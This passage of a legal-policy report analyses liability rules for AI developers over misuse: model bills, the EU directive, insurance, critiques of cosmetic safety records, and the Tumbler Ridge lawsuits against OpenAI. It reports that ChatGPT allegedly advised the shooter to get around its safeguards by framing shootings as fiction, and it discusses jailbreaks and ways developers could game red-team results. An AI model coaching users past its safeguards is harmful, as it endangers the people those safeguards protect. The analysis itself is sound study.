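In this example, the developer buys the records and skips the filter under negligence, and does the opposite under strict liability. The example is a little unfair to negligence, because a jury would probably give the developer some credit for having the filter. If the filter also raised the developer's chance of winning to 60%, it would save the developer $360,000 and be worth buying under either rule. Strict liability therefore has its biggest advantage where jurors can't tell whether a developer has good safeguards or only good records.

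### The Future of Life Institute's two bills

In July 2026 the institute published two model bills for state legislatures. Both stop a developer from arguing that the AI acted on its own, and both void contracts that pass the developer's liability to its customers. Only one removes the need to prove a defect.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products under a state's existing law, even when developers provide them as an online service. Courts may already be starting to do the same. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the judge in *Garcia v. Character.AI* let a design-defect claim over a chatbot proceed. Under the Act, the injured person would still have to prove a defect. The court would consider whether the safeguards were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaks, whether the red team had enough independence, expertise, time and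 access, and whether the developer tested again after material changes. Complying with regulations or industry practice would not by itself defeat a claim.

These factors concern the developer's conduct at least as much as its product, so a trial would look a lot like a negligence trial. Records might even count for more than they do now. The developer would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behavior for at least six years. If it could not produce relevant records, the court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case (an "adverse inference").

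The stricter bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and makes developers pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, defect or industry practice. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Property damage can accumulate over twelve months, so 26 attacks that each caused $40 million in damage within that period would qualify. The ARCH Act is nearly the opposite of the liability shield in Illinois SB 3444.

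### Bills in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in September. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue. The bill covers AI systems in general, not just frontier models, and would let people sue over careless design, careless warnings or a broken express promise. They could also sue over a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous, including when someone misused it in a foreseeable way. For such a defect, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had "exercised all possible care".

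A plaintiff claiming negligent design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The bill does not clearly extend this requirement to strict liability claims, so courts would have to decide what makes a model unreasonably dangerous. If they applied the alternative-design test, a strict liability claim would depend on much the same evidence as a negligence claim. For design claims, the bill would also let a court infer a defect from the kind of accident, which resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine.

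Hawley has since proposed a different test. He and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill on AI hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley planned to make developers liable for reckless design. Proving recklessness would require evidence of what a developer's staff knew, so the case could depend on a jailbreak log. At a hearing that week, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

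The House draft of October 2026 is Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The draft concerns harm caused by developers' agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). The hospital's attacker ran the ransomware himself, so the draft fits that case less well than one in which an agent broke into the network.

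Liability has some support in the White House too. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules. But existing law mostly means negligence and unsettled product claims, so he is not endorsing strict liability. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, so the AI LEAD Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

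### Where records still count

In a design-defect claim, the cost estimates and false-alarm counts that bear on the burden of precautions (B) in a negligence case help show whether a safer design was feasible. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a fix made after the injury to prove a defect, partly because allowing this might discourage companies from fixing things. But if the developer denies that a fix was feasible, the plaintiff can use the later one to show that it was. California doesn't apply this exclusion to strict product liability claims.

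A warning claim under the AI LEAD Act depends on what the developer knew or should have foreseen when the product "left the developer's control". A model that runs on the developer's own servers arguably never leaves that control, so even last week's entry in the jailbreak log could count as evidence of what the developer knew. Warnings do little to prevent misuse, though, because a criminal will ignore them and the victim will never see them.

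Under strict liability, the injured person must still prove causation, so chat logs matter as much as they do in a negligence case. If several developers contributed to a model, the ARCH Act would divide the cost among them according to how much each contributed to the harm, and their records would help a court decide each share.

Punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant, usually require something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard of a serious risk. A developer that confirmed a dangerous bypass of its safeguards and ignored it for weeks could face punitive damages, and its log would be the main evidence. If the developer had seriously tried to fix the problem, its records of that attempt would be its best defense.

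### The European Union's revised directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers both downloaded and online software, whether or not people pay for it. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A model that reached the market by December 9, 2026, stays under the old rules. However, the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, so a major update could bring the model under the new rules.

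Under the directive, the injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not carelessness. In *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm CMS writes that a model may be defective if its maker learned from red-teaming that it produces harmful output and could foresee such use. This puts slightly too much weight on the maker's knowledge. The directive's main test is whether the product is as safe as people can rightly expect, so a weakness nobody noticed can also be a defect. A red-team report is useful mainly as evidence that the weakness existed.

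Claimants in Germany or France will also find it easier to get that report. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to comply, the court presumes a defect.

The presumption works better against hiding a test than against never running one, because a developer can't disclose a report that doesn't exist. The EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. As CMS points out, it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. A court must also presume a defect if a product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Claimants may argue that the testing duty is such a rule, but it is unclear whether courts will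 agree.

The developer has a defense if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is objective, so the developer's own ignorance is no excuse. A developer might use this defense for a jailbreak that relied on a completely new technique. But the relevant period includes the time the product is still under the developer's control, so the defense becomes very weak once somebody has reported the jailbreak.

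The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had until December 9, 2026, to pass. Those laws can differ on the state-of-knowledge defense. Finland and Luxembourg didn't allow it under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such exceptions. National laws can no longer cap damages, as Germany's did at €85 million for personal injuries. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. The court has to apply the existing national law, reading it in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

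### Open models and small firms

Dean Ball warns in *How Should AI Liability Work* that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt". He writes that software developers have usually been hard to sue because most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world.

This would affect developers of open models most, because they can't monitor users or fix copies that people have downloaded. Under the institute's product bill, a developer isn't responsible for harm caused by someone else's substantial alteration of its model, unless it should have known that its release would make the alteration possible. Developers of open models know that people can remove the safeguards with further training, so this exception would rarely help them. The ARCH Act would make them liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version within five years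 of release.

Weil's argument implies that this is fair, since giving up the power to fix a model itself puts other people at risk. But Ramakrishnan's point about uncollected benefits is especially strong for open models, because researchers and small companies get much of the benefit without paying for it. A developer that earns nothing from a free model has little reason to accept five years of liability for it.

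The two model bills treat small firms differently. The ARCH Act exempts companies that build on, resell or use another developer's model. The product bill would make distributors and companies that use a defective model jointly and severally liable if their own conduct helped cause the harm. An injured person could then collect the full amount from any one of them, leaving that company to recover the others' shares. This contradicts the institute's summary of the bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which states that liability falls only on frontier developers and not on startups.

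The AI LEAD Act would put some of these firms at even greater risk. If a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, a company that uses its model can be liable in its place. A ten-person startup that built a service on a free foreign model could owe everything the model's developer would have owed, even though it never trained or tested the model. AI Frontiers adds that large laboratories have compliance teams to track differing state laws, while smaller companies may not.

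### When the developer can't pay

Ramakrishnan's developer, with $5 billion in assets, had too little to lose from a $200 billion catastrophe. Weil's answer combines strict liability with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Suppose the law required $20 billion of cover and the premium matched the risk. Moving from basic to advanced safety measures, which cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, would reduce the premium by

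0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million,

for an extra $40 million in safety spending. The developer would now adopt the advanced measures. The comprehensive ones would save it another $80 million but cost another $150 million, so it would stop there unless the required cover was above $37.5 billion.

It is unclear whether anyone would sell that much cover. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI harms seen so far, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). For catastrophes, however, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends following the nuclear power industry. The developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap well above what it could pay by itself, and would have to carry insurance. The cap makes the risk easier to insure, but victims would bear any loss above it.

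For risks that nobody can insure, Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose one in every 1,000 incidents of some kind would turn into a catastrophe costing $500 billion. A developer responsible for an ordinary incident would pay an extra

$500 billion / 1,000 = $500 million.

If the incident itself caused $10 million in damage, the punitive award would be fifty times the compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so a court might well strike this one down.

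A developer could also avoid the $500 million awards by spending $1 million on a patch that stops the $10 million incidents but does not make a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the size of an award to depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

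### Whether developers would still keep records

A developer that must pay whether or not it was careful can't avoid liability by using its records to prove care, and those records may still expose it to punitive damages. Its lawyers would have less reason to want detailed test reports, though its engineers would still want them because they can't reduce the cost of attacks without knowing which safeguards fail.

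Insurers would also want these records. In the insurance example, premiums fall when a developer improves its safeguards, which can only happen if the insurer has reliable evidence of the improvement. Under Weil's proposal for punitive damages, a court would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, and the developer's capability tests would be among the best evidence available.

Of the two model bills, only the product bill has a record-keeping rule, with a retention period of six years. A state that passed only the ARCH Act would have to rely on insurers, engineers and other laws to preserve the evidence.

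### The hospital case under a design-defect rule and full strict liability

Under a rule that requires a reasonable alternative design, the hospital group would have to identify a safer version of the model, again assuming the judge allows a claim for this kind of loss. If the attacker wrote in English, the obvious candidate is the $2 million stopgap filter. As under negligence, whether the filter was worth its cost depends on whether each account using the bypass had a 1% or a 0.5% chance of carrying out an attack. Nobody measured that chance, so the group would probably lose.

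If the attacker wrote in German, the group has a better case. The developer could have improved the classifier before release, at little expense, by adding German prompts to its training and tests. The group should win if its experts can show that the improved classifier would probably have blocked the request.

The institute's product bill would help the group even if the attacker wrote in English, because the court would consider whether the developer investigated and responded in time, including its failure to run the $20,000 search. The bill would also have required the developer to keep its logs for six years, so the group's expert could run the search during the lawsuit and find the eight accounts. Keeping logs that long would also mean storing a great many private conversations. The group should be able to prove a defect, but causation would remain difficult to prove. The logs might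 show that the attacker had several spare accounts, in which case banning one would probably not have stopped him.

Under full strict liability with no minimum size of harm, the developer should pay the $40 million. The 97% test result, the missed search and the cost of the filter would not affect whether it was liable. The group would have to show only that the model supplied the ransomware and that the ransomware caused the loss.

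The developer could still argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. A similar argument failed in Alaska after thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage in 1973 and set off a charge. The state's supreme court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable. A court that followed this decision would probably reject the developer's argument, since ransomware is a well-known use of a jailbroken model.

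If the developer had known it would have to pay, it would have had a good reason to run the $20,000 search on day 3, even without a deadline or a jury's opinion. Even on the lower estimate of risk, the search would have reduced its expected liability by about $0.8 million if the bans prevented half of such attacks.

The ARCH Act would usually not cover this attack, which caused far less than $1 billion in property damage and did not kill 100 people. The group could recover only if the attack significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. That would probably rule out a group that ran only a few of an area's many hospitals, but not one that ran most of a rural state's emergency rooms. If the group did qualify, the developer would be liable for its whole loss.

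The AI LEAD Act counts financial injury as harm, but it lists only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general as parties who can sue. The hospital group might therefore be unable to sue in its own name, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

The European directive is clearer, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes property used solely for professional purposes. The hospital group would get nothing under it, but a patient injured when the ransomware shut down an intensive care unit could sue. The attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability to the patient, and the state-of-knowledge defense would fail because the developer had confirmed the bypass two weeks before the attack. The developer's best remaining argument would be that information from the model caused the harm, and that the directive does not treat information as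 a product. The patient would answer that the defective product was the model itself, which still had a known bypass on day 17.

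## The view that safeguard records mainly protect the company

Suppose the hospital developer's files also contained a published safety framework, a policy on handling jailbreak reports and a summary of 2,000 hours of red-teaming. None of these documents would have closed the bypass before day 24. Skeptics predict that a court would find them reassuring anyway, and that developers who notice this will shift effort from safeguards to paperwork. Most of their evidence comes from other fields, mainly employment discrimination, corporate crime, privacy and workplace safety.

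### Procedures that courts accept as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work without requiring any particular procedure to prevent it. Employers adopted visible measures such as antidiscrimination policies, equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. As these measures spread, managers, lawyers and judges came to think of them as compliance. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations a law is supposed to govern end up deciding what it requires.

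Krieger, Best and Edelman tested the last part of this theory in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (2015). Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring if the judge treated a procedure as a sign of fairness without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In one case the researchers describe, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Under the company's policy, she was supposed to complain to the same supervisor, with no promise of protection from retaliation. The court ruled for the company, because "any reasonable policy will do".

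To see the size of the effect, take a worker with an even chance of winning at least part of the case. In the researchers' model, deference to one procedure multiplies the odds of winning by

e^(−1.10) ≈ 0.33,

which cuts the worker's chance from 50% to 25%. If the judge examines the procedure and finds it adequate, the chance falls to 23%. An unexamined procedure therefore helped the employer almost as much as one that had passed inspection. By 1999, judges deferred to at least one procedure in over 35% of district court opinions.

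These are correlations, and Krieger and colleagues accept that some judges may have decided for the employer first and cited its procedures afterward. They doubt this explains the whole pattern, partly because the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise ruled for workers more often. The study also can't show how many of these employers had discriminated, since some of the procedures that judges didn't examine may have worked well.

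*When organizations rule* (2011), an earlier analysis of the same opinions by Edelman, Krieger and three others, found that judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout and when the ruling turned on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motive. It is similarly hard to observe whether a developer takes misuse seriously, but much easier to check whether its filter stops a particular attack.

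### Cosmetic compliance

American law often reduces a company's liability if the company had an "effective" program for preventing misconduct. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that courts can't reliably tell effective programs from imitations, because the visible signs of a good program are easy to copy. She called programs "cosmetic" if they leave conduct unchanged.

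Krawiec expects compliance programs to cause two kinds of harm. A company that profits from misconduct can use them to buy legal protection without stopping the misconduct. Honest companies have to buy them too, because courts treat a company harshly if it has none. A small AI developer with good filters might therefore have to spend money on reports instead of on better filters. Krawiec's argument doesn't depend on managers acting in bad faith, and she accepts that most sincerely want to obey the law.

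Legal scholar Ari Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found a similar pattern in privacy compliance. One executive told him that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us", and 11 of the 13 compliance professionals he interviewed agreed. He also found that companies often use privacy assessments, which are meant to identify risks to users, to reduce their own risk of fines and lawsuits. An AI developer could make the same mistake by ranking jailbreaks by how much they would embarrass the company rather than how much harm they could do.

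Outside checks can become cosmetic too. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Google to have an independent assessor review its privacy program. The 2012 assessment concluded that Google's controls were working, but Waldman, who read a redacted copy that may have left out some of the evidence, found that the only evidence was Google's own statements. An independent verification organization that relied on a developer's own jailbreak log would have the same weakness.

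Thirteen interviews are a small sample, and Waldman conceded that it was too early to tell how much courts would defer to these documents in privacy cases. The interviewer in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* thinks many privacy programs are generally good, but agrees that they have serious shortcomings.

### Demonstrating safety and producing it

In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish "safety work", such as risk assessments, meetings and forms, from the "safety of work", which is whether people get hurt. They argue that evidence of safety work often takes the place of evidence of safety, because safety is extremely hard to measure.

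*Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a 2020 talk to Australian workplace inspectors, argued that a worker who stops to think about hazards before starting a job may avoid an accident, but writing down that she stopped mainly helps her employer prove it later. The talk also mentioned a 26-page document Provan had seen on how to spray weeds with a non-toxic weedkiller. Inspectors tend to check paperwork because they can't watch every site, and road crews work differently when a supervisor is there. Even the staff who produce the paperwork may not know what it is for. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals often couldn't state an objective for their tasks.

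An AI developer can prevent harm by retraining a classifier or closing an attacker's account, but a report on the number of hours of testing can't prevent harm by itself. Red-teaming improves safety only if somebody acts on the findings. Rae and Provan think safety work sometimes makes a big difference, and they don't want companies to abandon it. A company would also find it hard to stay in business if it couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough for safety.

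Misuse safeguards are easier to test after an incident than most workplace safety measures, such as those at roadworks, where the original conditions can't be recreated. An expert can repeat an attack on a model if the developer has kept that version of the model and its filters. Courts therefore have less justification for relying on paperwork alone.

### How this could happen with misuse safeguards

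The law requires reasonable care but doesn't specify how many attacks a developer must test or how quickly it must fix a bypass. A developer can therefore offer a document as evidence of care, which costs much less than building a better safeguard. If a court accepts the document without examining the safeguard, the developer saves money, and its managers have a reason to spend more on documents the next year.

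A developer could advertise its red-team hours. Suppose $30,000 buys either 1,000 hours from novices or 100 hours from experts. Novices find a serious jailbreak once every 2,000 hours on average, and experts find one every 50 hours. If discoveries come at steady rates, the chance of finding nothing is

e^(−0.5) ≈ 61% with novices, and e^(−2) ≈ 14% with experts.

The novices give the developer ten times as many hours to advertise and a much better chance of a clean report, but the experts would teach it more about its weaknesses.

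A developer could also choose a test set it expects to do well on, such as last year's jailbreaks. If its classifier blocks 97% of those and 80% of new ones, the developer could publish only the 97% figure.

Reporting only finished fixes is another way to look better. Say a developer confirms 20 bypasses, fixes 12 of them in an average of six days, and still has the other eight open after 60 days. Its report could give an average of six days. Counting the open ones, the average is already

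(12 × 6 + 8 × 60) / 20 ≈ 28 days,

and it will rise until the developer fixes them.

Finally, a developer could write a framework too loose to violate. If the hospital developer had promised only to "consider interim measures as appropriate", staff could have kept that promise by considering them for ten minutes on day 3 and then doing nothing until day 24.

### Criticism of published AI frameworks

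The most detailed criticism comes from researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers call their standard aspirational, so the low scores alone don't prove that these companies are careless.

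The wording they found is more damaging. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Several measure risk against what their competitors are doing, which could let the whole industry's standards slip together. No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic did promise outside reviews about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". (The researchers scored its May 2025 framework, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.)

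Two of their examples come from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, but the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released that July, had already exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a public report on a model's abilities and test results, although its framework promised to share such results.

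Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company with excellent safeguards would score badly if its framework was short, and a company that ignored its own strict promises would still score well. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

Other reviewers have had similar trouble finding out what companies do in practice. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that there are no standardized outside audits and cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

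The evidence for the skeptics' predictions is uneven:

| Practice | Status | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising red-team hours | Observed | Anthropic publicized its hours in 2025, but also what the testers achieved |
| Hiring weak testers to get a clean report | Predicted | None in these studies |
| Choosing favorable test sets | Mostly predicted | Cunningham and colleagues chose and scored a blend of classifiers on the same data, but disclosed it |
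| Reporting only finished fixes | Predicted | Anthropic's post on restoring Fable 5 omitted the date of Amazon's report, but one post can't show a pattern |
| Writing loose frameworks | Observed; motive unknown | Discretionary wording in most of the twelve frameworks |
| Weakening or breaking promises | Observed | xAI's missing limits and model card |
| Courts accepting records unexamined | Predicted | Inferred from employment cases |
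| Effort moving from safeguards to documents | Predicted | Inferred from privacy and workplace safety |

Vague wording can have an innocent explanation. A developer may not know which safeguards its next model will need, and a rigid promise could commit it to the wrong ones. But the developer can still commit to deadlines for responding to jailbreaks.

### Replies to the skeptics

One reply is that writing rules down forces people to make decisions. A developer that has to write down who can stop a release and on what grounds has to settle that before it is under pressure to launch. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% on this criterion, which was the strongest part of their rules on decision-making. However, this reply works only for specific rules, because a company can write "may consider pausing" without deciding anything.

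A better reply is that records let outsiders catch failures. Critics could accuse xAI of breaking a promise over Grok 4 because the company had published the promise. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light*, a 1986 employment case, the employer said its rule against employing relatives had prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband worked there. The court read the rule and ruled for her, finding that the promotion wouldn't have broken it and that the employer had often not applied it to men.

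The employment data also support this reply. Judges examined slightly more procedures than they accepted without examination, and they rejected nearly half of those they examined. In the model, a finding that one procedure was inadequate raised a worker's chance of winning from 50% to about 99%. That figure exaggerates the benefit of examination, because judges probably found the worst procedures in cases that were already strong. A careless company's records can therefore hurt it if somebody reads them closely, and an injured person's lawyers are paid to do that.

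California's frontier AI law also relies on outside scrutiny. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a law that leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, but gives the government power to verify their claims. Without that verification, the public would have little more than the companies' own accounts.

The strongest reply is that a standard can require results as well as procedures. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that hiring and promotion goals with deadlines increased the number of women and minority managers when employers were held accountable for meeting the goals, while diversity training had little effect. An AI standard could similarly require a developer's safeguards to stop a set share of attacks, rather than require a certain number of testing hours.

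Companies can also game test results. Waldman cites a study of diesel emissions rules, which warns that manufacturers may design for the test instead of improving safety more broadly. An AI developer could do this by training its classifier on the test prompts. A standard would be harder to game if outsiders wrote new attacks for each test and kept them secret until the test began.

### Evidence that would count against the skeptics

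Court decisions could disprove the skeptics' claim about deference, which is essential to their argument. Once there are enough rulings on AI misuse, researchers could classify them the way Krieger and colleagues classified the employment opinions. The claim would be wrong if judges nearly always asked whether a safeguard worked before relying on records of it. Jury verdicts would be harder to study because juries rarely explain them.

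An auditor could use developers' own files to test whether records lead to safer products. The auditor would pick 100 red-team findings at random and count how many led to a change that stopped the same attack when it was retried. If 85 did, developers would clearly be using the reports to fix problems, but a count of only ten would be good evidence that the reports mainly protect the company, as skeptics claim, unless most of the other findings were too minor to fix.

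Researchers could also compare safeguards before and after a new documentation rule takes effect, using fresh attacks written by outsiders. If safeguards became harder to defeat at developers the rule covered but not at similar developers it didn't cover, that would suggest the rule contributed. But there are so few leading developers that one company's improvement could distort the result.

Higher framework scores alone would not refute the skeptics. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company adopting the best provisions in the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. A company could reach that score by copying its competitors' wording, without changing any of its filters.

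## How safeguard records have been used in lawsuits so far

As of early December 2026, no court had decided whether an AI developer's safeguards met the standard of reasonable care, and no jury had returned a verdict in a suit over violence planned with a chatbot. The skeptics' prediction that judges will accept safeguard records without examining them is therefore untested. By September, OpenAI alone was fighting more than 50 suits over deaths and other harms (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). In the best-known suits, both sides are already using the company's records in their arguments.

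### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the shooting (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR).

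The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. They accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. British Columbia's government also sued on September 21. It wants money for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

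The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people", and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The central allegation, made by the province and reported in Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, is that company leaders rejected this recommendation. The plaintiffs who sued in September blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane.

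The evidence for this is still thin. One of the September complaints makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but has no direct knowledge of it. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and said public relations played no role. His quoted remarks do not address whether the investigators recommended calling the police. Whatever the investigators wrote in June 2025 would be the most important safeguard record in the case, and the plaintiffs will need discovery to get it.

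According to Lawfare, OpenAI said it didn't call the police because the conversations did not meet its threshold for a report, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI's explanation and the plaintiffs' allegation may both be true, since the investigators could have found the threat credible but not immediate. The shooting came eight months later, which fits OpenAI's account. But the plaintiffs can reply that the threshold itself was careless, because people often plan attacks for months.

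The alleged recommendation matters because a flag alone would be a poor reason to call the police. Suppose that a report costs $100,000, including the harm to users reported wrongly, and that a school shooting causes $100 million in harm. Under the Hand formula, a report is worth making if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a shooting. If 1 in 100,000 flagged users would carry out an attack, and the police would stop a third of those they heard about, the chance is 1 in 300,000, which is too low to justify reporting every flag. But suppose trained investigators pick out a few accounts, and 1 in 100 of those users would attack. The chance rises to 1 in 300, so the company should report them. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's files might contain some of the real ones, such as how many accounts investigators recommended reporting each year.

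The police's response also matters for causation, because the failure to warn made no difference if the RCMP would have done nothing with a warning. OpenAI has used this kind of evidence to argue that the suits belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September, in which it argued that the suits concern British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there. However, the records of OpenAI's own decision concern a company based in San Francisco.

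OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn and that a psychotherapist's special duty does not apply to it. It filed the motion some weeks before a less redacted text became public on December 7, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If the judge agrees with OpenAI, she may not have to decide whether the threshold was reasonable. The plaintiffs could still argue that ChatGPT's own answers helped the shooter.

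### What 1,800 refusals prove

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times.

The refusals show that the model's safeguards worked at least some of the time. But the jury would also need to know how many dangerous requests ChatGPT answered. The number depends on a refusal rate that OpenAI's count does not reveal:

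| If ChatGPT refused this share of dangerous requests | Dangerous requests in total | Requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,818 | 18 |
| 97% | 1,856 | 56 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 200 |
| 50% | 3,600 | 1,800 |

Even 18 answers could be too many if one of them gave the shooter something she needed. An average is also a poor measure of the worst conversations. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If so, an earlier answer may have made some later refusals easier to avoid. This account does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's numbers, since a model can refuse 1,800 times and still give that advice once.

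The number of refusals could even help the plaintiffs. If several hundred were on the second account, the plaintiffs could ask why nobody at OpenAI reviewed that account. A company could cheaply have staff review any account that gets, say, 100 refusals in a month. OpenAI might answer that many refusals are responses to harmless prompts, or that the model's refusals do not alert the people who investigate accounts. The second answer would explain why nobody noticed, but it would also reveal a gap in the safeguards.

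OpenAI has better evidence on causation. The plaintiffs allege that updates in the fall of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that after a series of cautious answers, she complained about the new version and said she would use another AI model. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This suggests that the safeguards frustrated her, and perhaps that she did some of her planning elsewhere. Still, the remaining use could have included the conversations that mattered most. The fall in use is also irrelevant to whether OpenAI should have called the police in June.

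The 500 suggestions to seek help are weaker evidence of reasonable care. They may have been good advice, but a person planning to kill others can ignore them, and they do not alert the victims.

OpenAI could also defend the June ban as a real precaution, since it took away the shooter's account. How much protection a ban gives depends on how quickly a banned user can return. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer measures this before release. If OpenAI had similar tests, a finding that most banned users needed weeks to get a new account would support its decision to rely on a ban, while a finding that they needed only ten minutes would help the plaintiffs.

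### Judge Corley's order on the chat logs

Most of these arguments depend on the conversations, which OpenAI tried to keep sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the cases in federal court in San Francisco, refused to seal them in full. American courts presume that the public may see court papers, so OpenAI needed specific and compelling reasons for secrecy. Corley found that it had none, and called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the conversations.

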